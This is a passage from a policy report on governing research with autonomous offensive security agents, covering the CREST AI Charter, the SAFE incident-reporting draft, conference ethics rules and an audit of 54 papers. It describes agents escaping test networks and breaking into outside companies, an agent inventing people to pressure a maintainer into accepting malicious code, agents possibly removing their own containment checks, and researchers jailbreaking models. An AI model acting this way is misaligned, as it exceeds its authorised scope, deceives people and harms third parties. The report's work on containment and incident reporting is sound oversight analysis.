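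Whether a norm took hold depended most on whether someone could enforce it. The Asilomar statement and the IETF draft were both specific, but only the Asilomar statement had a funder behind it. The Menlo Report was vague but gained influence once conferences could reject papers for not following it. Google had enough control over its own findings that it didn't need a forum. These are a few well-known cases, so they may overstate how often such efforts succeed, but they suggest that forum organisers should find someone to enforce a norm before they settle its wording.

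### Where AI agents differ

Containment of AI agents meets the first condition, since the break-ins of 2026 gave laboratories a specific failure to prevent. The comparison with Asilomar is weaker on the other two, because this research costs so little to start. Happe and colleagues point out that the expense of setting up a biological laboratory limits abuse, while an existing language model costs very little to start using or to copy. A molecular biologist in 1975 usually needed a grant, which gave the NIH its power, whereas the Toronto worm ran on a free model. A funder can still impose conditions on a university team, but it cannot impose them on a company that pays for its own research or a hobbyist who needs no funding.

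Another difference is how quickly the technology changes. The NIH took 16 months to turn the Asilomar statement into full guidelines. Open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in less than half that time, so a forum that took as long would be writing about models that had already been replaced. The interim rules the NIH adopted the day after Asilomar are a better precedent than the finished guidelines.

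Autonomous security research has only a partial counterpart to the weakened bacteria. A cryptographic check tied the Toronto worm to its test network, much as weakening kept the bacteria from living outside the laboratory. But a scientist could test whether a bacterium survived outside the laboratory and then rely on the result for some time. An agent that can rewrite its own code might remove such a check, and a stronger model might get around a barrier that had held the previous one.

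The scientists at Asilomar began with strict rules and expected to relax them as they learned more, and the NIH did so within four years. An offensive agent, however, can become more dangerous with each better model, as AISI learned when it relied on its experience with weaker ones. A containment rule for agents would therefore need an expiry date, so that a laboratory had to justify its barriers again for each new model.

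## What the forums of 2026 have written

Industry forums wrote several texts in 2026 that could guide autonomous security research. CREST, which certifies security-testing firms, published a charter on the responsible use of AI. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, drafted a scheme for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum published papers on the risks of the most capable models. The alliance's draft lists events that members must report and sets deadlines, so it is specific enough for a member to violate, while the CREST charter is much less specific. Neither text settles when an agent under test may use the internet, although open connections led to several of the summer's incidents.

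### What a CREST signatory agrees to

CREST first published its nine principles for AI-enabled security work in March 2026. According to Poireault (2026), in *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*, it reviewed existing frameworks, took contributions from its members, collected feedback from industry leaders at its events and had its technical committee validate the result. The CREST AI Charter followed on 12 June, when Simpson (2026) announced about 60 founding signatories in *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter*. By the press launch on 9 July there were 73, roughly a tenth of CREST's members.

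Signatories agree to support the principles publicly, to recognise them as a practical foundation for using AI responsibly and to help shape trusted services. CREST also invites organisations outside its membership to sign, including universities, government agencies and AI developers. These organisations must confirm their commitment to the principles, name an authorised signatory, agree to appear on a public list and show a legitimate interest in the field. The conditions don't include providing evidence that an organisation's work follows the principles.

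Poireault writes that the Charter "mandates" human oversight and that firms "are required" to protect their clients' data, although the terms of signing are weaker. A firm that signed and changed nothing would arguably have broken its word, but the terms include no inspection that could show this and no grounds for removing the firm from the list.

CREST's principles describe what a responsible firm does, and the fourth comes closest to containment. Under that principle, competent staff oversee AI activities, including autonomous ones, and intervene where needed. The activities stay within defined organisational controls and, where relevant, a scope agreed with the client. The firm also uses technical and procedural controls to keep AI from being used outside its authorised purpose.

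This principle would have caught some of the summer's failures. AISI ran its exercise without live monitoring, so nobody could intervene until security staff noticed the data transfers. The principle would have helped less in OpenAI's case, where competent people were overseeing the work but made the wrong decision about the June alert.

The third and eighth principles could also help with offensive agents. Under the third, firms should keep traceable records of their AI use, which investigators need after an accident. Under the eighth, they should identify the outside AI providers they depend on and assess the risks. A careful assessment might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access, although the principle doesn't mention test environments.

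CREST qualifies many of these commitments. Controls should be proportionate to the risk, firms keep records for outside assurance "where appropriate", and they maintain fallback arrangements "where practical". Some flexibility makes sense because CREST's members do very different jobs, from responding to emergencies to writing threat reports. But these qualifiers leave each firm to judge how much control is enough, so two firms could run the same agent under very different controls and both claim to follow the principles.

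A bigger limitation for research is that CREST wrote the principles around clients, whom seven of the nine mention. This suits an ordinary penetration test, in which the client owns the network and is the most likely victim of a mistake. But the companies that Anthropic's models attacked weren't anyone's clients, and the open-source maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive wasn't either. A university that builds its own test network has no client, so the requirement for an agreed scope wouldn't apply to it.

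CREST describes its approach as self-regulation and hopes to make government regulation less necessary, but it treats the Charter as a beginning. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that it was critical to move quickly to "thorough standards that can be independently assessed against". CREST's *Helping shape the future of AI in cybersecurity* sets out a later roadmap of assurance schemes for five areas, including the security testing of AI and the use of AI in threat-led penetration testing. In early September all five were still "coming soon".

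If those schemes arrive, CREST could enforce them, because it already certifies firms, and customers look for its certificates. The 2002 disclosure draft had no comparable means of enforcement. The working group advising on the schemes is open to non-members and, according to CREST, includes academics and regulators, but its published list of contributors consists almost entirely of security firms and consultancies and includes no university. Standards written by this group would probably suit commercial testing better than they would suit experiments like the Toronto worm.

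### A draft two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure

Nvidia, which makes the processors that most AI models run on, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The alliance started with about two dozen members. By 4 August it had more than 120, including Visa, BlackRock and Capital One, and had proposed a body called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). SAFE would collect reports of AI incidents and work out what they have in common.

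Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. They published the text as a request for comments, an early draft that anyone can criticise or propose changes to online.

Hugging Face's role was valuable because it had been the victim of an escaped agent and knew what a victim needs to be told. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies responsible for most of the disclosed incidents, had not joined the alliance when it published the draft. Like anyone else, they could comment on the draft, but they had not committed to following it.

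### From an incident to a public report

Under the draft, a member would go through these steps, most of which Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes:

1. An organisation joins. The drafters want AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".
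2. A reportable event occurs. Members would report any case in which an AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses.
3. The member preserves the evidence. This includes the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its use of tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials it had.
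4. It warns the affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of data.
5. It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
6. It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days when appropriate. Security, legal and investigative reasons can limit what it publishes.
7. It provides an update on its repairs within 90 days.
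8. SAFE compares the incidents, looks for failures that keep recurring and recommends controls. It could also publish tests, detection rules and secure configurations for others to reuse, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

The first seven steps are mostly duties, and an outsider with access to the records could check whether a member had carried them out. The eighth is an aim, because nobody can promise that the reports will show a pattern.

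The drafters also wrote, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and added that believing an environment was simulated doesn't remove the duty to report. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation. Under this rule, a company in the same position could not avoid reporting the attacks by arguing that they were a harmless misunderstanding.

The rule on probing is weaker because it depends on what the operator suspects. An agent might test the defences of a hospital's server for days without getting in. Someone watching will soon suspect a problem, which makes any further probing reportable, but if nobody is watching, the rule never applies. A careful laboratory would therefore file more reports than a careless one. The drafters could avoid this by making the agent's first unauthorised probe reportable, whenever the operator discovers it.

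Most of SAFE's deadlines would have changed little in the summer, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all went public within about a week of identifying their incidents. Only AISI would have missed the deadline for a first report, by one business day. SAFE would therefore mainly have affected events that the organisations did not think serious enough to announce.

### Which near misses count

The duty to report "certain near misses" may be the most useful part of the draft, but it is also the least settled. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Muncaster (2026) reports that Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near-miss reports to be the most valuable, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. Krell also points out that ordinary vulnerability disclosure doesn't suit agents, because when a model uses access it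 should not have had, there may be no faulty software to patch and no flaw to add to a vulnerability database.

The summer's incidents show how much the definition of a near miss matters. AISI's agent tried to get malicious code into a public project, but a maintainer refused it. Almost any definition would include this, because the agent acted against a real person and only that person's judgement prevented harm.

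OpenAI's agents are a harder case because they got onto the internet without permission weeks before they attacked anyone. That access would count as a near miss if the term covers any event that could have led to harm outside the test. If it covers only failed attacks on outsiders, OpenAI would have had nothing to report in May. This narrower definition would keep the number of reports small but leave out the earliest warning of the year's worst incident.

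A possible solution is to report every case in which an agent contacts a system outside its permitted scope, whether or not anything happened. Staff could apply this rule from network logs, without guessing how bad the result might have been. It would produce more reports, some of them trivial, such as one about an agent that opened a public web page by mistake. SAFE could accept those as monthly counts and ask for a full report only when an agent had tried to get past a barrier.

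### The aviation comparison

The drafters modelled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since the 1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send it confidential reports of unsafe events, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the harness, the software around a model that handles its actions, is like an aircraft's flight recorder because it records everything the agent did.

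This comparison combines two separate systems. The NASA system collects voluntary accounts of events that fell short of an accident. Flight recorders mostly matter after an accident, when government investigators read them and the airline has no right to refuse. SAFE would ask for the kind of evidence that accident investigators use but would have only the powers of a voluntary reporting system.

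It would also lack one of the protections that make people willing to report to NASA. The American aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. SAFE offers no such safe harbour, and an industry group couldn't offer much of one, because a private agreement doesn't bind prosecutors or courts. After Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, a company's lawyers have good reason to worry about what goes into a confidential report.

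Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security companies have long exchanged information about attackers, but that information is usually about what someone else did wrong. The habit may not carry over to SAFE reports, in which a company would describe its own mistake.

NASA also takes reports from individuals, so a pilot doesn't need the airline's permission. SAFE's main duties fall on member organisations, so an engineer who thought an alert should have stopped a test might have to persuade the managers who let it continue. A route for individual reports would help, provided SAFE could protect the identities of the people who used it.

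### Who would run SAFE, and what has happened to it

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, describes SAFE as a way to learn from incidents without focusing on blame or enforcement. A member that concealed an incident would therefore risk its reputation and perhaps its place in the group, but SAFE would have no power to search its records. The proposal calls for independent governance, with no single company or part of the industry controlling the findings. It is unclear whether the government observers would see confidential reports.

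Nvidia, which founded the alliance, handed responsibility for it to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*. This partly addresses the concern about control by one vendor, but Nvidia still has a commercial interest in the alliance's cause because organisations that run open models on their own machines need processors.

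SAFE has moved more slowly. In early September, Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) still described it as proposed, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. No final version appears to have followed. OpenAI and Anthropic still had not joined the alliance when it moved to the Linux Foundation. In August, Cybersecurity Dive had questioned how much support the guidelines would get, partly because the two companies were not members.

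The alliance has so far delivered more software than rules. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia contributed OpenShell, a program that restricts what an agent can see, touch and do. Uber contributed a system that reconstructs the chain of causes behind an agent's actions, which it already uses on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. OpenShell could help contain agents, and Uber's system could help preserve evidence. Members don't have to use either tool, and they haven't agreed on when an agent must be contained.

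Open-source projects depend largely on volunteers, and Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asked how anyone would validate what they contribute. Signing code cryptographically shows who published it but not whether it works. A laboratory using a donated sandbox would still have to test it against the agent it planned to run.

### What the largest developers share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum has the members that SAFE lacks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All four companies that acknowledged break-ins in 2026 are members. Microsoft and Amazon have also contributed software to the Open Secure AI Alliance, so they could share ideas between the two groups.

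Three of the papers listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* are directly relevant. A technical report of 13 February covers managing advanced cyber risks. An issue brief of 12 May covers information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and another of 3 June covers security practices for AI agents. The Forum calls the practices in the June brief "emerging", which fits its usual role of recording what its members do or are considering. Companies can learn from such papers but are not bound by them. All three papers predate the summer's disclosures, so they could not take account of what went wrong.

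The members have made one firmer commitment. In March 2025 the Forum announced that they had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in the most advanced AI systems. In principle, the agreement gave OpenAI a way to warn its competitors when its agents got online in May 2026.

Anthropic nevertheless began its own review only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. Either OpenAI had shared nothing about the events in May, or what it shared did not lead Anthropic to search its records. OpenAI's security leaders didn't know the full story at the time, so the failure may have started inside the company rather than in the Forum. Still, an agreement to share information does little if staff don't recognise that an event is worth sharing. The six companies would benefit from a common definition of a near miss as much as SAFE would.

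The Forum's small size makes agreement easier and lets its members discuss sensitive details that they would not share with 120 organisations. But its members do not include universities, independent testers or victims such as Hugging Face. A warning shared only within the group would not have reached Irregular's smaller customers or a laboratory running an open-weight model.

### Research agendas and manifestos

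Scientific meetings have produced another kind of text, the research agenda. The Singapore Consensus, which AI researchers first drew up at a conference in 2025, sets priorities for safety research in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. An agenda like this can lead funders to pay for better containment methods, but it doesn't set rules that a laboratory could follow or break.

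The April workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl was closer to the subject. Its organisers planned a manifesto, which would be a natural place to set out what containment and redaction should involve. A group of 25 can settle technical details that a coalition of 120 organisations would struggle with. But with only four participants from companies, it would have had limited knowledge of how industrial laboratories run their tests. It also could not make anyone follow its proposals, so a conference, a funder or a body like CREST would need to adopt them.

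### One experiment under the charter and the draft

Suppose a university and an AI company run an exploit-finding agent for a week. The university builds the test network, and the company supplies the model. The agent has internet access so it can download tools, and the partners intend to publish a paper and the agent's code. Both have signed the CREST Charter and joined SAFE. On the fifth day, the agent gets into the web server of a small business that has nothing to do with the experiment.

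The table shows how much guidance the two texts would give them. The entries for SAFE are based on the Linux Foundation's summary and reports in Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Question | CREST Charter | SAFE draft | Left to the partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the agent use the internet? | No specific rule; the work must stay within defined controls | No rule before the test; unauthorised access to outside systems must be reported | Which addresses the agent may reach |
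| Who reviews containment? | The signatory's own competent staff, with outside assurance where appropriate | Nobody before the test; SAFE examines failures afterwards | Who can stop the experiment from starting |
| What may they publish? | Client data only for agreed purposes; no rule on papers or code | A factual report on the break-in within 30 days, when appropriate; no rule on the research itself | Whether to redact the paper and release the agent |
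| Who must hear of the breakout? | Clients, if it disrupts their service; no duty to tell outsiders | The business as soon as possible, and SAFE within four business days | Which partner sends the warning |

The partners would get little help before the experiment. They could satisfy CREST by writing down their controls and putting a competent person in charge, and still leave the connection as open as they liked. They would face a stricter rule if the model were an unreleased one from Anthropic with reduced safeguards, because the company's terms for outside testers require offline work by default. The scientists' October letter recommends the same default for everyone, but it is not binding.

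Once the agent broke into the business's server, SAFE would clearly require the company running the agent to save the logs, warn the business and file a report, even if the agent had believed that the server was part of the test. Under CREST's principles, the company should already have kept reviewable records, which would help it reconstruct what happened. If it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, it could also warn the other members.

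In the partnership, the university would hold the network logs and the company would hold the records of the model, and each might assume that the other would call the business. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar misunderstanding about internet access. If only one partner had joined SAFE, it might not have the right to submit the other's logs. The partners should therefore agree in their contract who stops the test, who keeps which records and who calls the business. A forum could save them work by publishing a standard clause.

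Publication would also be a problem if the agent had reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a widely used router. The partners would owe the public a factual report within 30 days, but the router's maker might need 90 days to repair the flaw. The draft allows for security constraints, so the partners could describe the break-in and leave out the flaw. Neither text covers whether they should later release the agent that found it. The ARTEMIS and Toronto teams could therefore have made their opposite decisions about their code under either text.

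### Why reporting was easier to agree on

SAFE sets out how to report a failure but leaves the barriers that might prevent one for later. The forums of 2026 have thus roughly reversed the order followed at Asilomar in 1975, where scientists agreed on levels of containment and postponed the question of how to monitor compliance.

One reason is that reporting requires little of a company until something goes wrong. A rule that agents must work offline would affect every test, and Irregular argues that some tests need the internet to give realistic results. Limits on publication would be even harder for the Open Secure AI Alliance to adopt, because its members joined to promote open models and tools. They can all support reporting without giving up that goal.

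The drafters also had familiar deadlines to build on. American rules require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, and European data-protection law requires organisations to notify the regulator of many data breaches within 72 hours. Project Zero made 90 days a common period for fixing vulnerabilities. Lawyers and security staff know how to work to these limits, but there is no equivalent deadline for containment.

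SAFE could help to fill that gap if it works as planned. Collected incident reports would show which barriers fail most often, and the exchange could use them to recommend configurations for test networks. CREST could then write some of these configurations into its assurance schemes and check whether firms use them. Containment rules would then be based on evidence, and CREST could enforce them on commercial testers. The exchange would work much better with records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have seen more agents escape than most of the alliance's members.

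## How guidelines become research practice

A written rule starts to shape research when someone can withhold something from a team that ignores it. Five groups can do this to teams researching offensive agents, at different points in a project.

| Who decides | What they can refuse | When | Who is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference chairs | Publication | After the experiment | Companies that don't submit papers, and anyone who posts a preprint |
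| University ethics boards | Permission for a study | Before the experiment | Teams outside universities, and most studies without human participants |
| Funders | Money | Before and during the work | Anyone who pays for their own research |
| Certifiers such as CREST | A certificate | When they assess a firm | Researchers who don't sell security tests |
| AI companies | Access to a model, or to a version with fewer safeguards | Before and during the work | Users of open-weight models |

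### Permission, money and certificates

University ethics boards are the only academic check that normally comes before an experiment, and their main job is to protect human participants. A study in which an agent attacks virtual machines in a sealed laboratory has no human participants, so it usually doesn't need approval. Happe and Cito want boards to review any study in which the agent reaches its target over the public internet, because an accident could then harm people who never agreed to take part. This rule would be easy to apply, since a network connection is simpler for a board to check than a researcher's estimate of the risk.

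Happe and colleagues suggest going further, with specially mandated boards that would assess, before anyone published a new offensive model, how easily it could spread. Institutions in the life sciences already review work that could help someone make a biological weapon in much the same way. The boards would need members who know the subject. USENIX, which runs the USENIX Security conference, warns authors not to expect ordinary ethics boards to understand security research well.

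Funders can set conditions for university teams, as the NIH did for biologists. The agencies that funded the Toronto worm, for example, could have asked for an outside review of containment before releasing the money.

CREST has influence over firms that sell security tests because it can withdraw their certificates, but university laboratories don't hold these certificates. Happe and colleagues describe an older debate about whether anyone should teach people to break into computers. Supporters proposed codes of conduct, supervision and certification as safeguards, but these are similarly limited because they only reach people who take the training.

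### The Linux kernel patches

Conferences began to take ethics review more seriously after a scandal in 2021. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had submitted deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They used false names and didn't ask for consent, because they wanted to see whether the project's reviewers would notice the flaws. They said they had stopped the patches before anyone merged them.

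The university's ethics board decided that the study was not research on human subjects, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's leading conferences, accepted the paper. Both overlooked the maintainers, even though the researchers were testing their judgement, taking up their time and putting their software at risk. The board had applied a definition designed for medical and social research, and its decision did little to settle whether the study was acceptable.

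In April 2021, after another researcher at the university sent in patches that looked faulty, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole university. Volunteers then rechecked more than 400 of its earlier contributions and found most of them sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. The maintainers penalised the university faster than any academic body did, because they controlled something it wanted. But the ban also affected people who had nothing to do with the study, and the rechecking took up more of the victims' time.

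The Minnesota case resembles what happened at AISI in 2026, when an agent invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code. An ethics board could have stopped the Minnesota deception because researchers had planned it. To anticipate the agent's unplanned deception at AISI, a board reading the proposal would have had to ask what the agent might do with an open internet connection.

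### What the scandal changed

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues) traces how ethics rules developed at the four top security conferences, drawing on 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 researchers, half of them senior. In 2022, the year after the Linux paper scandal, the IEEE symposium and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees. Nine interviewees mentioned the Linux paper when they explained why ethics had become more important.

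These committees look at papers that a reviewer has flagged. One or two members read the paper, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the conference chairs decide. The process has two weaknesses. A reviewer interested only in the technical result may not flag anything, and by the time the committee sees a paper, the experiment is over. Two senior interviewees recalled a service that let authors ask about ethics in advance, but it closed because few people used it.

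Ethics was already gaining ground at the four conferences before the scandal over the Linux paper. USENIX Security first mentioned it in its call for papers in 2013, the NDSS Symposium in 2015 and the other two in 2017. The share of papers using ethics-related terms had been rising since the early 2010s, and it reached 22.3% in 2024. The Menlo Report came out in 2012 after years of discussion, but no call mentioned it until 2022, which could suggest that scandal changes practice and consultation doesn't. However, one senior interviewee called the Linux paper only a catalyst. Submissions have also more than doubled since 2020, so the conferences needed more formal procedures anyway.

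The scandal and the consultation probably contributed in different ways. The scandal persuaded conferences to appoint people who could examine a paper and recommend rejection, and the consultation had already produced principles those people could use. A forum on offensive agents may therefore be useful even if nobody adopts its text at first, provided the text is ready when the next incident makes people look for one.

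Rules written after a scandal are also limited, because people write them to prevent the last failure. The Linux case was about harm to people during an experiment, so conferences learned little from it about an agent that behaves perfectly in the laboratory but that someone else misuses a year later.

Conferences can also demand too much. USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for every paper in 2025, which surprised many authors. It rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round of submissions, mostly because the section was missing. Supporters had a good reason to require it of everyone, since the authors with the worst ethical problems often don't realise they have any. But one conference chair told Hantke and colleagues that almost everyone hated the requirement, and some junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write it.

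### The conference rules for 2026

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences: the four that Hantke and colleagues studied, plus EuroS&P and AsiaCCS. The six asked authors for different things. The table covers the four largest, using the calls for papers from USENIX, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the NDSS Symposium and ACM CCS.

| Conference | Ethics section | Telling makers about new flaws |
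|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Compulsory | As soon as researchers find them, unless they can justify a delay |
| IEEE symposium | Compulsory, but may consist of the word "None" | By the deadline for replying to reviewers |
| ACM CCS | Only if the work raises ethical concerns | Given as an example of how to reduce harm |
| NDSS | Optional | Authors should at least discuss their plan for serious flaws |

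Neither EuroS&P nor AsiaCCS required a titled section in every paper.

USENIX had the most demanding rules. Authors had to identify everyone their work might affect, now or in the future, describe the harms they had and hadn't reduced, and explain why they went ahead with the research and then with publication. According to the guidelines, the right choice is sometimes not to do the research. ACM CCS adopted the same guidelines by reference, without a joint forum between the two conferences.

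On dual use, however, even USENIX asked researchers only to "think broadly" about good and bad effects, not to take any particular steps to prevent misuse. A team could accurately describe the danger of its agent, release the agent and still comply with the rule.

The conferences also encourage release. USENIX Security's open-science policy, introduced in 2025, requires authors to share their code and data. According to secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*, papers that don't comply are rejected even after acceptance. For 2026, USENIX allowed exceptions if authors explained them, for example to keep an attack method from being used before defences are in place. ACM CCS has similar exceptions and suggests sharing a redacted version. These policies make science easier to check, but they also make release the default for offensive agents and require a justification for withholding them,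 which is the opposite of what supporters of vetted access want.

Reviewers could examine the code in confidence even if it isn't released to the public. In its 2027 call, USENIX asks authors who can't publish their materials to submit them for review anyway, if possible. This is a small form of vetted access, and it answers the objection that nobody can check a paper whose code is secret.

The same call, USENIX (2026), in a version dated 7 July, made the ethics section optional again, though it still strongly encourages one. This ended the strictest of the six rules on ethics sections after two editions of the conference. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little analysis and wants to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks. It keeps an ethics committee and can still reject papers. The change could improve the review of offensive agents if it frees the committee's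 time, but it also removes the prompt for authors who haven't noticed a problem.

### What 54 papers reported

Happe and Cito's audit is the best evidence of how researchers in this field behaved before the 2026 rules. It covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 35 came from an index of published research and 19 were preprints that cited one of two early papers in the field.

They scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report and the conference rules. Four cover whether the paper has an ethics section, identifies the people affected, weighs harms against benefits and recognises dual use. A fifth covers whether it considers how better models would change the risk. The other six concern action: protecting the laboratory, consulting an ethics board, reporting new flaws, telling a model's maker about ways around its safeguards, limiting release of the agent and advising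 defenders. On most points, a paper could score "explicit", "partial", "absent" or "not applicable".

| What the authors reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the laboratory environment | 49 | 91% |
| Recognising dual use, at least partly | 31 | 57% |
| Releasing the source code | 21 | 39% |
| Including a titled ethics section | 20 | 37% |
| Getting around a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
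| Taking a concrete step against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Weighing harms against benefits and explaining the decision | 4 | 7% |
| Telling the model's maker about a safeguard bypass | 0 | 0% |

Nearly four times as many papers recognised dual use as reported doing anything concrete about it. Most teams did protect their own laboratories, partly because isolation takes few resources and stops an agent from wrecking the researchers' machines. Preventing misuse by strangers brings the researchers no such benefit.

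The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a concrete step. Happe and Cito counted restricting access to the agent for security reasons, reporting flaws or safeguard bypasses, and giving defenders advice specific to language models. They didn't count general advice, such as tightening a system's settings. If they had, about a third of the papers would have qualified.

Missing explanations matter even more. In 23 papers, the authors released neither code nor prompts and didn't say why. Some may have been worried about misuse, while others may not have got round to publishing. Happe and Cito's most generous count, which treats every unreleased agent as a deliberate precaution and accepts general advice, found that 38 papers (70%) took some step against misuse. The true share could lie anywhere between 15% and 70%, so the audit is much stronger evidence of poor reporting than of careless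 conduct.

Papers that recognised dual use were more likely to come with public code or full prompts (19 of 31) than those that didn't (8 of 23). This may be because teams that publish an agent feel more need to discuss its risks. Whatever the reason, a rule that makes authors discuss dual use can't be expected to reduce releases by itself.

The audit has other limits. One person did most of the scoring, with two language models as a check. The auditors or their co-authors wrote five of the papers, which the auditors included to avoid favouring themselves. The audit also left out benchmarks and evaluations of what models can do, so it doesn't cover the kind of testing that went wrong at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Neither the ARTEMIS study nor the Toronto worm is among the 54 papers, although both teams explained their precautions at length.

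Relying on the top conferences is also a problem because only two of the 54 papers appeared at one of the six whose rules Happe and Cito used (USENIX Security in 2024 and AsiaCCS in 2025). Some of the preprints may appear at these conferences later, but most of the published papers came out at less influential venues. Two researchers told Hantke and colleagues that papers published outside the top conferences have little effect on the field or on a career. That may be true of scientific influence, but attackers can use a paper's code regardless of where the paper was published.

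### What a repeat audit would have to show

Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit provides a baseline for judging the rules but doesn't test whether they work. Happe and Cito are sceptical of the rules, pointing out that authors can satisfy most of them by describing who might be harmed. A study in a sealed laboratory rarely needs review by an ethics board, and an agent that uses known attacks finds no new flaws to report. They want conferences to ask what concrete steps prevent harm and what risk remains.

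To show that the guidelines had changed research practice, a repeat audit would need to find more papers with concrete steps against misuse. If ethics sections became nearly universal while the 15% figure stayed the same, the rules would have changed little beyond what authors write. Auditors should also separate teams that deliberately kept their code private from those that never mentioned it, since the lack of this distinction accounts for most of the uncertainty in the first audit.

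The new audit would also have to be larger. If 16 of 54 papers reported a concrete step, twice as many as before, a difference that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Auditors would also need a comparison group, because practice might improve everywhere after the incidents of 2026. They could compare papers submitted under strict rules with papers from conferences without them, or USENIX papers from before and after the ethics section became optional. The first audit included only two papers from the six conferences, so finding enough papers could be difficult.

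A conference could appear to have improved the field when its rejections had only sent careless authors elsewhere. The audit would therefore have to follow preprints as well. It would also have to check some claims directly, by looking for public copies of the code or asking AI companies whether they had received a report.

### Few places to report a bypass

None of the nine teams in the audit that bypassed a model's safeguards reported telling the model's maker, though three other teams did contact a maker about dangerous abilities they had seen. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see bypasses as a routine part of building an agent. But the companies share the blame, because many of them gave researchers nowhere to report a bypass.

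Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public channel for reporting flaws at 36% of the companies, although an international standard on receiving such reports had existed since 2014. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups:

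- 46 were proactive and explained how to report AI flaws.
- 115 accepted reports but didn't mention AI flaws.
- 103 excluded AI flaws or had no disclosure policy.

Uptake varied by type of business. Only 8% of model developers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science platforms. Many AI companies are young and put growth first, which may explain part of the gap. The companies that updated their policies mostly did so late. Seven made AI-related changes in 2023 and at least 20 did in 2024, generally after researchers and real incidents had drawn attention to the problem.

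Even a company with a good policy might not accept reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted such reports. Google's explanation was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. This reasoning doesn't fit an offensive security agent, whose victims are outside the session, although it makes sense for a chatbot that produces a rude answer.

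Piao and colleagues collected policies only up to August 2025, and a written policy doesn't show how a company treats the reports it gets. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe similar problems in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that most of these routes required a confidentiality agreement with no end date. When Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to another developer in October 2025, he got only an automated reply. Both authors have a stake, since Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers.

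Barton-Cooper and Gleave found one good exception, a programme Anthropic had recently opened for reporting cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme came after the US government's directive in June, and Anthropic had no equally open channel for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference, which fits the history of the conference committees. The programme opened too late for most of the teams in the audit to use it.

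A common guideline could address both sides of this problem by requiring researchers to report bypasses and companies to accept the reports, reply within a fixed time and allow publication afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would pass each report to every affected company. In July 2026, a group of American universities took a step towards this with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to an established centre for coordinating disclosure. The tool still depends on companies choosing to respond.

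### Terms of access to models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for vetted defenders could become the quickest way to turn a guideline into practice. Unlike a conference, an AI company can refuse a researcher access before the work starts, and someone who needs a model with fewer safeguards has a strong reason to accept the conditions that come with it.

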